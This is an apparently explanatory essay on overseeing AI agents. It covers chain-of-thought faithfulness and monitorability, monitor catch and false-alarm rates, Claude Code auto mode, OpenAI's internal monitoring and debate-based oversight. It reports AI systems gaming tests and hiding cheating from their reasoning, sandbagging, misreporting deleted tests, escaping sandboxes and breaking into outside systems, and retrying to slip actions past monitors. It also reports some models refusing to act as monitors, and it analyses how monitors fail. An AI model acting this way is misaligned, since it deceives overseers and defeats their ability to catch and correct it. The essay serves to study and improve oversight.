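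An organisation can test whether any of this works by planting known errors among an agent's requests and counting how many its reviewers catch. This is more useful than surveying how much people trust the agent, because it measures whether they catch errors. The test needs a fair number of planted errors, however. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, or 60%, their true catch rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that tracking reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge their staff instead of helping them.

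Careless approvals may also affect the next version of the agent. Developers commonly train language models on people's feedback, and they often judge agents partly by whether users approve of the results. If tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training on those approvals will produce more such summaries, which will be even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk but have not shown that it is happening. If it happens, agents' explanations will become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

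## Do explanations report what the machine actually did?

An explanation is plausible if it convinces its readers, and faithful to the extent that it reports what actually produced the output. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the explanation gives the applicant's low income as the reason. The loan officer finds this convincing and lets the refusal stand. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful but implausible explanation can be more useful. One program recognised atheists by the word "Posting", which made no sense, but a faithful explanation let researchers find the fault.

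An unfaithful explanation can mislead monitors as well as people. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test because its code keeps failing, but writes that the test is obsolete. A person who reads this may approve the deletion. A monitor may also approve it, and if the monitor reviews it first, no person will see it. A monitor added to make up for hurried reviewers can therefore be misled by the same false statement that would mislead them, unless it also checks the test results.

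Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something they control, in the model or its input, and checking whether the explanation changes as it should. They can't compare the explanation with the model's true reasons, because anyone who had those in readable form would not need the explanation. Asking readers which explanations they prefer doesn't measure faithfulness either, because readers can only judge whether an explanation is plausible.

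### Tests of feature attribution

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and made the maps again. A network with random weights cannot recognise a bird, so a map that really shows how the trained network recognised one should lose its original pattern.

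Some maps changed when the network's higher layers became random, including those that simply measure how much the output moves when each pixel changes slightly. But the maps from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation barely changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in any picture without using the network. People expect to see an outline of a bird as the reason for the answer "bird", which is probably why the method had seemed to work.

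Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed that uninformative maps can easily get high scores. They also found that a network keeps much of its original pattern of activity when only its upper layers are randomized, so there is a limit to how much even a good map should change.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a limit that applies to Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if the credits for a sum of two models equal the sums of the credits for each model. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any of a rich class of functions,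 such as those a neural network can represent.

Suppose a model scores loan applicants on income alone, with an average score of 0.2, and gives one applicant 0.6. Completeness requires the method to credit her income with the difference, 0.4. Her explanation would be the same whether the model's score keeps rising with income or peaks just below her income and then falls. Yet earning £1,000 more would help her in the first case and hurt her in the second.

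Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem persists with many features. Suppose someone uses the credits alone to decide whether a small rise in a feature would raise the output. Whatever rule they use, there are models for which

$$P(\text{answers yes} \mid \text{truth is yes}) + P(\text{answers no} \mid \text{truth is no}) \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives exactly 1, so the credits cannot guarantee anything better than guessing.

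The theorem does not rule out attribution for simple models. In a linear model, anyone who knows that the applicant's income is above average can tell from the sign of the credit given to income whether more income would raise her score. People can also get the answer without attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. Answering the applicant's question takes only one more run, with £1,000 added to her income.

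Given these results, attribution has narrower uses than its early supporters expected. It is still a quick way to find suspicious inputs in models that work on tables and images, such as the stray letter R in the chest X-rays. An analyst should then confirm the suspicion by changing that input. For language-model agents, most of the debate about faithfulness is now about the chain of thought.

### Planted hints

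The standard test of a chain of thought changes the model's input in a way that researchers know will influence it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask the question again with a hint towards another option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A.
3. Keep the cases where the answer moves to A. The hint is the only thing that changed, so it is very probably the reason, after allowing for answers that would have moved by chance.
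4. Read the model's reasoning in those cases and count how often it admits to using the hint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations from GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mentioned hints that biased the models' answers. In one test, the researchers arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always A. Across 13 kinds of reasoning task, such hints cut accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported the biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

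Those models reasoned step by step only because the prompt asked them to. Newer models learn during training to reason before they answer, and Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. One kind of hint was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned using this hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

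Anthropic also trained a model in six artificial settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings, fewer than 2% of its explanations mentioned doing so. This result is more worrying than the others because monitors are meant to catch behaviour such as exploiting a flaw in a test.

Planted hints mainly detect reasons that a model makes up for an answer it has already reached. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists two other ways reasoning can be unfaithful. First, writing out the reasoning may help a model compute its answer even though the words don't describe the computation. Researchers test for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer gets worse. Second, the exact wording may carry information that an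 ordinary reader would miss, in which case performance should drop when researchers paraphrase it. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports tests covering all three.

### Reasoning that a model cannot do without

The main defence of chain of thought, made by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, is that using a hint takes so little work that a model can do it without writing anything down. But a language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so when a task needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper to multiply two eight-digit numbers. A model could therefore leave out many influences on its answers and still be unable to carry out a long plan without writing much of it down.

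Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity "fragile" because new training methods or designs could let models do more of their reasoning internally.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that the defence has a gap even while models still need to write ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). A model may need written reasoning to reach its answer but not to take account of one particular fact. They gave models difficult classification tasks, such as choosing between ten thyroid conditions, and removed one fact at a time. If a model gives an answer with probability *p*₁ when it has the fact and *p*₀ when it doesn't, then at least this share of those answers owes something to the fact:

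$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose a model makes the right diagnosis in 50% of runs when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't. *R* is then 20%. If the model's reasoning uses the patient's sex in only 2% of the correct runs, the reasoning leaves out most of that influence.

The researchers counted the reasoning as necessary for an answer only if the model gave that answer less than 1% of the time when made to respond immediately. On the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers from a small model called Qwen3-8B, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason. Both facts seem to have affected the answers through the reasoning. When the researchers supplied the missing fact only after the model had reached an answer, the patient's sex had just 7% of its usual effect and the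 thyroxine entry had 14%.

Bürger and colleagues tested models only on harmless tasks, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have. They also had to assume that any fact with a sizeable effect deserves a mention. They still expect written reasoning to reveal anything a model must work on for many consecutive steps, and monitoring was almost perfect in earlier experiments on such tasks. If they are right, a chain of thought is much better evidence about a model's plans than about its prejudices. It could show an agent working out a ten-step fraud, but it gives a loan applicant little assurance that her sex did not count against her.

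### From faithfulness to monitorability

A monitor doesn't need a complete account of what a model did if the text contains enough to show whether the model misbehaved. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) therefore measures monitorability, which it defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Its 13 evaluations are of three kinds:

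- Intervention tests resemble planted hints. OpenAI changes something in the model's surroundings and checks whether a monitor can tell that this affected the answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and check whether a monitor can tell which one the model used.
- Outcome tests check whether a monitor can predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

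The main score rewards a monitor for finding the property when it is there and for not reporting it when it isn't:

$$\text{score} = \text{catch rate} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})$$

A monitor that catches 90% of cases and raises false alarms on 20% of the rest scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI reported encouraging results in December 2025. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every test than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing power to do this, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A company can therefore get more readable reasoning by using more computing power, at least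 for now.

Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, made monitoring more accurate. Monitors got more information from the reasoning the model wrote while working out its reply than from the reply itself, which was evidently less open.

Monitorability was very low, however, in a test of whether models' reasoning reveals that they are trying to please the user. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so the scores may not carry over to real work.

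### What training does to the reasoning

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. If the grader scores only the result, training favours reasoning that helps produce good results, however that reasoning looks. If the grader also marks down reasoning that looks bad, a model that plans to cheat can raise its score by not cheating or by leaving the plan out of its written reasoning. Both earn the same score, so training may produce a model that still cheats but no longer mentions it.

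In an experiment at OpenAI, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a coding model for reasoning about cheating. Its reasoning looked better afterwards, but the model went on cheating. Suppose a model cheats in 30 of 100 attempts and its reasoning reveals 27 of them. After training against suspicious reasoning, it might cheat in 25 of 100 attempts and reveal two. Its developers would see detected cheats fall from 27 to two and might think they had nearly solved the problem, even though 23 cheats went undetected.

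OpenAI says it therefore does not show the reasoning to its graders, so that a model is not penalized for what it writes there. But this means that when a monitor finds a bad plan in the reasoning, the company cannot use that finding directly in training without risking making the monitor less useful.

The company has also broken the policy by accident, when graders scored the reasoning in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI's investigation suggested that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the investigation in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (RL is reinforcement learning) and mostly agreed with its analysis. A small amount of accidental grading may therefore do little harm, but this doesn't show that deliberate and sustained grading would be safe.

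Hiding a model's reasoning from graders removes the most direct pressure on it, but training can still change it in other ways. A length limit encourages shorter reasoning, and the model may also learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low scores. In 2025 OpenAI tracked monitorability through two large training runs and found no meaningful decline, but it warned that much larger runs might cause one.

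### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had made widely available. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models.

Most of the fall came from Astra writing much shorter reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same effort setting, and more often writing little or none. The difference mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of similar length, but it remained in a test of destructive actions and in one where OpenAI added a patient's opinion to medical questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. Turpin and colleagues had found much the same in models more than three years older.

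Astra's actions and final answers, however, revealed more than Sol's did. In the medical test, for example, its answers more often acknowledged the patient's opinion. But monitors that could read everything, including the reasoning, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

Astra can also do much more than Sol without writing out any reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute gave both models competition mathematics problems to answer immediately, and estimated how long a person would need for the problems that each model solved half the time. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, although the institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. This is the most serious finding against relying on monitoring chain of thought, because it means a model can do more tasks without writing anything down.

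OpenAI cautions that its findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which its staff told Astra to avoid detection. Astra sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide its reasoning on tasks that required lengthy reasoning. The danger should therefore be greatest for misbehaviour that takes little reasoning. However, the shorter and less informative reasoning also appeared in ordinary tests, and in one experiment Astra's reasoning revealed less when it had information about the monitor, even though nobody had told it to hide anything.

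According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is also less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. That is a good reason to worry less about any single action, but a weaker reason to worry less about monitorability, because poorer monitoring makes it harder to tell whether a model that behaves well in tests also behaves well elsewhere. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

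The cause is still uncertain. OpenAI has focused on controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as to write only in lower case. Readers can rely less on reasoning that is highly controllable, though controllability doesn't make it false. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Astra followed such instructions 93% of the time and Sol 48%. Unlike in earlier models, this ability grew especially during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, so keeping them away from it was apparently not enough to prevent the change.

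Press reports suggested another possible cause, a "looped" design that lets a model do more computation before it writes each piece of text. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed these reports, and the company is quite confident that design changes do not explain the rise in controllability. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could not read a model's reasoning at all.

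Evidence from other developers is mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although the new model's reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic reports slightly higher controllability in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier version, but finds less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models. The companies use different tests and mostly run them privately, so outsiders cannot reliably compare their models.

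OpenAI says that if later models show similar declines, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking into ways to reverse the trend and alternatives such as monitors that read a model's activations. It also says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit, which it has not specified, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

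## How much do machine monitors catch, and how many false alarms do they raise?

To measure how much a monitor catches, researchers need transcripts in which they already know which agents misbehaved. METR (2025) published MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts of 21 AI models working on software and research tasks. It deals mainly with reward hacking, where a model cheats on a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could.

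MALT contains 103 examples of genuine cheating. METR's staff found them by searching old test runs for suspicious scores and for words such as "hack" and "exploit", and read every suspected case before including it. They also looked for genuine sandbagging, but found little beyond runs in which a model gave up early, perhaps innocently. So they told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks without getting caught. Its reasoning often mentioned this instruction, so a second model edited the mentions out, changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". MALT contains 1,505 of these prompted runs and 1,014 runs that people checked and found harmless.

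METR's monitors were ordinary language models that read each transcript in pieces and scored it from 0 to 10 for misconduct. METR compared them at a false-alarm rate of 5%, because its staff had time to review about that many false alarms during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the cheating and 78% of the sandbagging.

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. The best caught nearly all the cheating but still only about 80% of the sandbagging. One likely reason is that cheating leaves traces in an agent's code, whereas sandbagging may appear only in its reasoning. METR found that hiding the agent's reasoning from monitors made them worse at detecting sandbagging but made little difference for cheating. Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to act as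 monitors when given METR's original prompt.

Some of the missed cases were blatant. In METR's tests, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program slowed the scorer's clock by a factor of a thousand instead. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

These catch rates probably overstate what monitors would catch in real use. METR warns that its prompted cases are often obvious, and that a model good at sandbagging might look exactly like a weaker model, in which case no single transcript would reveal the sandbagging. There are also few genuine cases. With about a hundred examples of cheating, a measured catch rate of 87% is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 92%.

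MALT also can't show how common misconduct is, because METR went looking for it. Other tests can't easily measure this either, since models may behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the tests overstated how often they ignored warnings.

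### One real flag in 600

A 5% false-alarm rate is manageable for a few hundred test runs but a serious problem when bad cases are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, 100 of them bad, and its monitor catches 80% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Bad actions | Harmless actions | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 999,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
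| Flagged by the monitor | 80 | 49,995 | about 1 in 600 |
| Still flagged after a second check | 72 | about 500 | about 1 in 8 |

A person who spent five minutes on each of the monitor's flags would work for about 52 hours, on average, to find each bad action. They would probably stop paying attention long before that. Computer security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day. Srikumar and Nguyen report that many of these alerts are false, that analysts routinely miss critical ones, and that 71% of analysts experience burnout.

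A better catch rate would hardly help. Even if the monitor caught all 100 bad actions, only about one flag in 500 would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would help far more. With the catch rate still at 80%, about one flag in 14 would be real.

METR's usual summary score can hide this problem. It measures how often a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, and the best monitors did so 96% of the time for cheating. But a monitor can rank most pairs correctly and still give its highest score to one harmless transcript in a hundred, which would be far too many here. Users can't always fix this by raising the score at which the monitor flags a transcript. METR found that most monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, so moving the threshold within that range would change little.

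In the last row of the table, every flag goes to a second check that keeps 90% of the real flags and 1% of the false ones. A person would need about 48 hours to review all the remaining flags, compared with more than 4,100 hours without the second check, but eight more bad actions would be missed.

This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, so the second is no more likely to flag a harmless action that the first wrongly flagged than any other harmless action. That is optimistic for two language models reading the same transcript. If the second check kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 10,000 would remain and only one flag in 140 would be real.

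### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common bad cases are, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly all of them. The estimate is possible because someone who knows a monitor's false-alarm rate can subtract the false alarms from the total without finding out which flags were false.

If a share *p* of cases is bad, the catch rate is *c* and the false-alarm rate is *a*, then the monitor flags a share *f* of all cases, where

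$$f = cp + a(1-p)$$

Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{f-a}{c-a}$$

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 transcripts are bad. A monitor with the same rates as before flags 800 of them and 450 of the 9,000 harmless ones, or 12.5% of all transcripts. The formula gives (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10%, which is the correct share of bad transcripts, even though the monitor missed 200 bad transcripts and more than a third of its flags were false. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

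When misbehaviour is this common, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate only slightly. If the true rate were 5.5% and the analyst assumed 5%, the estimate would be 10.6%. An error in the catch rate matters more. If the monitor caught only 40% of real cases because they were subtler than the test cases, the estimate would fall to 4.7%, less than half the true figure.

When bad actions are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate makes the estimate badly wrong. In the example with 100 bad actions in a million, the monitor flags 5.0075% of actions, so the estimate depends on the 0.0075% left after subtracting the assumed false-alarm rate of 5%. If the true rate were 5.1%, the analyst would estimate about 1,430 bad actions instead of 100. If it were 4.9%, the estimate would be negative.

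Measuring a 5% false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 180,000 cases that somebody has confirmed are harmless, and even then the error in this example would remain. With MALT's 1,014 confirmed harmless runs, the uncertainty is more than one percentage point in either direction. So a company could use a monitor like this to find out whether its agents cut corners in 5% or 15% of their tasks, but not whether they attempt something catastrophic once in 10,000 actions or once in 100,000.

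### Auto mode in Claude Code

The most detailed figures from a monitor in everyday use come from Anthropic, which makes and sells it. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked users to approve commands and changes to files. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

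Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a monitor that works in stages, as Watcher does. Fixed rules let through routine actions, including edits inside the user's project. A language model then quickly checks everything else and is instructed to block when in doubt. It checks whatever it has flagged a second time, more slowly.

Anthropic tested this two-stage check on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of bad ones. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Of the actions the quick check flagged, the slower check also flagged about 89% of the bad ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The earlier example assumed 90% and 1%.

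If 100 of 1,000,000 actions were bad, a monitor with these rates would block 83 of them and about 4,000 harmless ones. Only about one block in 49 would be justified, but most of the mistaken ones would never reach a person, because auto mode gives the agent the reason for the block and lets it look for a safer way to do the task. It brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry, so a monitor can raise many more false alarms without causing problems if they go back to a machine than if they go to people.

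Retries also give a badly behaved agent more chances to get a forbidden action past the monitor. If it tried three versions of the action, and the monitor had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through 43% of the time. Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds a safer approach.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions, but none of the changes it tried did more good than harm.

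The 17% is also imprecise. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out any bad action that nobody noticed.

Auto mode's monitor does not read the agent's messages, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve something. Anthropic found that adding these messages and the agent's tool results made the monitor worse at spotting agents that went too far. Watcher did better with the agent's messages, so whether a monitor should read them may depend on the monitor and the kind of fault it has to catch.

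A monitor that misses 17% of bad actions can still catch more than people do. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less to lose than people working on their own code, which probably made them less careful, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

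Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, and because another AI model graded the harm.

The miss rate varies enormously with the test:

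| Test of auto mode | Bad actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions by staff's agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 | Anthropic |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% of 1,000 | – | Anthropic |
| Dangerous commands from the study with testers | 11% of 1,053 | – | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | – | Anthropic |
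| Ambiguous requests | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 | besthub.dev |

The last row comes from a stress test that besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises. The test used 128 scenarios built from four routine tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project's code or cancelling a computing job. The scenarios deliberately put things the agent had permission to touch next to things it did not. Another Claude model labelled which actions were bad, and people checked its labels.

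The percentages imply that fixed rules let through 51 of the 115 missed actions, so the language model never saw them. The model missed about 70% of the bad actions it did see. These scenarios are harder than ordinary work, so the 81% is no better than the 7% as an estimate of auto mode's everyday miss rate. But they mainly test how well a monitor judges what the user has agreed to, which is where Anthropic found most of its own monitor's mistakes.

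Anthropic also reports an outside evaluation of attacks hidden in web pages and files. Only 0.09% succeeded against its newest models with no permission checks at all, and none succeeded in auto mode. The monitor therefore added very little protection in this test, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it.

### OpenAI's internal monitoring

The number of alarms a monitor raises means little unless we also know what share of risky conduct it catches. OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its staff use is an example. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports the company's account of the first five months, in which a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking checked tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation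 triggered the most serious alert.

At that level of severity, the monitor raised false alarms on fewer than one run in 10,000, far below the 5% in METR's tests. But a monitor can achieve such a low rate by flagging only the most blatant cases. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic. The monitor did flag every incident that employees reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice, and those incidents are probably also the easiest for a monitor to detect.

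A monitor can catch problems only where it is running. OpenAI said in March that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July came from a cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company has since extended its monitoring. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its current monitors, they alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of this result. OpenAI also expanded the system knowing what the agents had done, so the replay is weak evidence of how it would handle something new.

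A real case in September is better evidence. A model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. But we can't tell from one success how many other cases they missed.

The new system starts with activation probes, which OpenAI sets to flag too much rather than too little. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the system also sends a random 5% of what the probes don't flag to the next stage, to look for misbehaviour they don't recognise. This should reveal common misses but not rare ones. In the example of a million actions, the monitor missed 20 bad ones. A 5% sample of the unflagged actions would contain one of those on average, and none about 36% of the time.

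### Costs and delays

Monitoring with AI can be expensive, though paying people to read the same material would usually cost far more. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent about $400,000 on AI use to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The roughly 1,300 transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. A transcript of one million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take 65,000 hours, so METR paid about $6 per hour of human reading avoided.

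Monitoring everyday work is a continuing expense for a company, unlike a one-time investigation. Monitoring in stages can make it much cheaper. Srikumar and Nguyen report that this approach let Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one safety check, which looks for policy breaches in what its models write, from 23% to about 1%. Anthropic says auto mode uses only a small number of extra tokens per action, and it has stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for them.

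Auto mode can also save time because the agent doesn't have to wait for a person. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic still recommends that people review risky changes to live systems.

Delay is a bigger problem for monitors that read transcripts afterwards. In March, OpenAI's monitor reviewed each run within 30 minutes of its end, so an agent that worked for ten hours could do damage the whole time before any review began. The company now checks its internal coding agents and the training of its most advanced models at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. It is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

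In the September case, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitors raised it, and up to 18 minutes after the breach. That was much faster than at Meta, where Srikumar and Nguyen report that an internal agent exposed sensitive data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. But Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, so an 18-minute delay would have cost it more than $180 million.

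## Can a monitor be both capable and independent?

A company whose monitor misses too many bad actions can build it on a more capable model or add a second monitor. Either way, the model best able to interpret an advanced agent's actions is usually the one that runs the agent, or a similar model from the same company trained on much the same text. If the agent treats a dangerous command as routine, a monitor built on either model may do so too, and a web page that tricks the agent may also trick the monitor. An older or smaller model may have different faults, but it may be unable to interpret what the agent has done.

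The choice between capability and independence is a matter of degree, because monitors can be more or less capable and more or less closely related to the agent. It depends on how quickly oversight gets worse as the monitor falls behind the agent in capability, and on how much a second check helps when it shares the faults of the first.

### Debate in front of a weaker judge

Debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers, is meant to let a weaker human or machine judge supervise strong models. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). They argued that the judge doesn't have to find the answer, or even follow the whole argument, as long as the debaters can narrow their disagreement to something the judge can check.

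Suppose a model calculates that 1,024 invoices add up to £1 million, and the judge has time to read only one invoice and do a few small sums. The model's opponent disputes the total. The model must then give a total for each half of the pile, and the opponent picks the half it disputes. After ten rounds only one invoice is in dispute, and the judge reads it. If the first total was wrong, at least one of the half-totals must be wrong too, so a good opponent can always trace the error to one invoice.

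Irving and colleagues showed that, in theory, a judge who can do only a short calculation can get the right answer to any question in a class called PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters argue. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, such as who wins certain board games with perfect play. A judge who reads one model's written proof, with no opponent to challenge it, can settle only questions in a class called NP, such as whether a large number has a factor below a certain size. Most experts believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

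Real debaters are not perfect. In the invoice example, the opponent has to identify which half is wrong, but a model may detect that a long argument reaches a false conclusion and still be unable to find the faulty step. The judge must also get the last small point right. Some questions, such as whether a company should buy a rival, may never be reduced to a point that anyone can look up.

The debaters must also really compete. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) warn in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true. Two copies of one model could also leave an error unchallenged without cooperating, because neither notices it.

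In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks the same year. Judges did better with a debate than with a single model arguing for an answer that might be wrong. But judges with a debate outperformed judges answering alone mainly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and the results on other tasks were mixed.

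When a judge can't see a text, having each side quote from it can help a great deal, and the clearest gains in 2024 came in this setting. The more important problem for monitoring is that someone supervising a much more capable agent may have the whole transcript and still not understand it.

### How oversight holds up as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues looked at the gap in ability directly. They set models against each other in four games, with one side as the overseer and the other trying to defeat it, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer has a rating of *E*ₒ at a game and the other model has *E*ₛ, then

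$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_s - E_o)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins about one game in 11. The researchers measured general ability separately, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. They fitted curves to show how much an advantage in general ability helped in each game, and used these curves to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher in general ability.

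| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the other model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate does so much better than the others only because a judge who guesses is right half the time, so its 51.7% success rate is barely better than chance.

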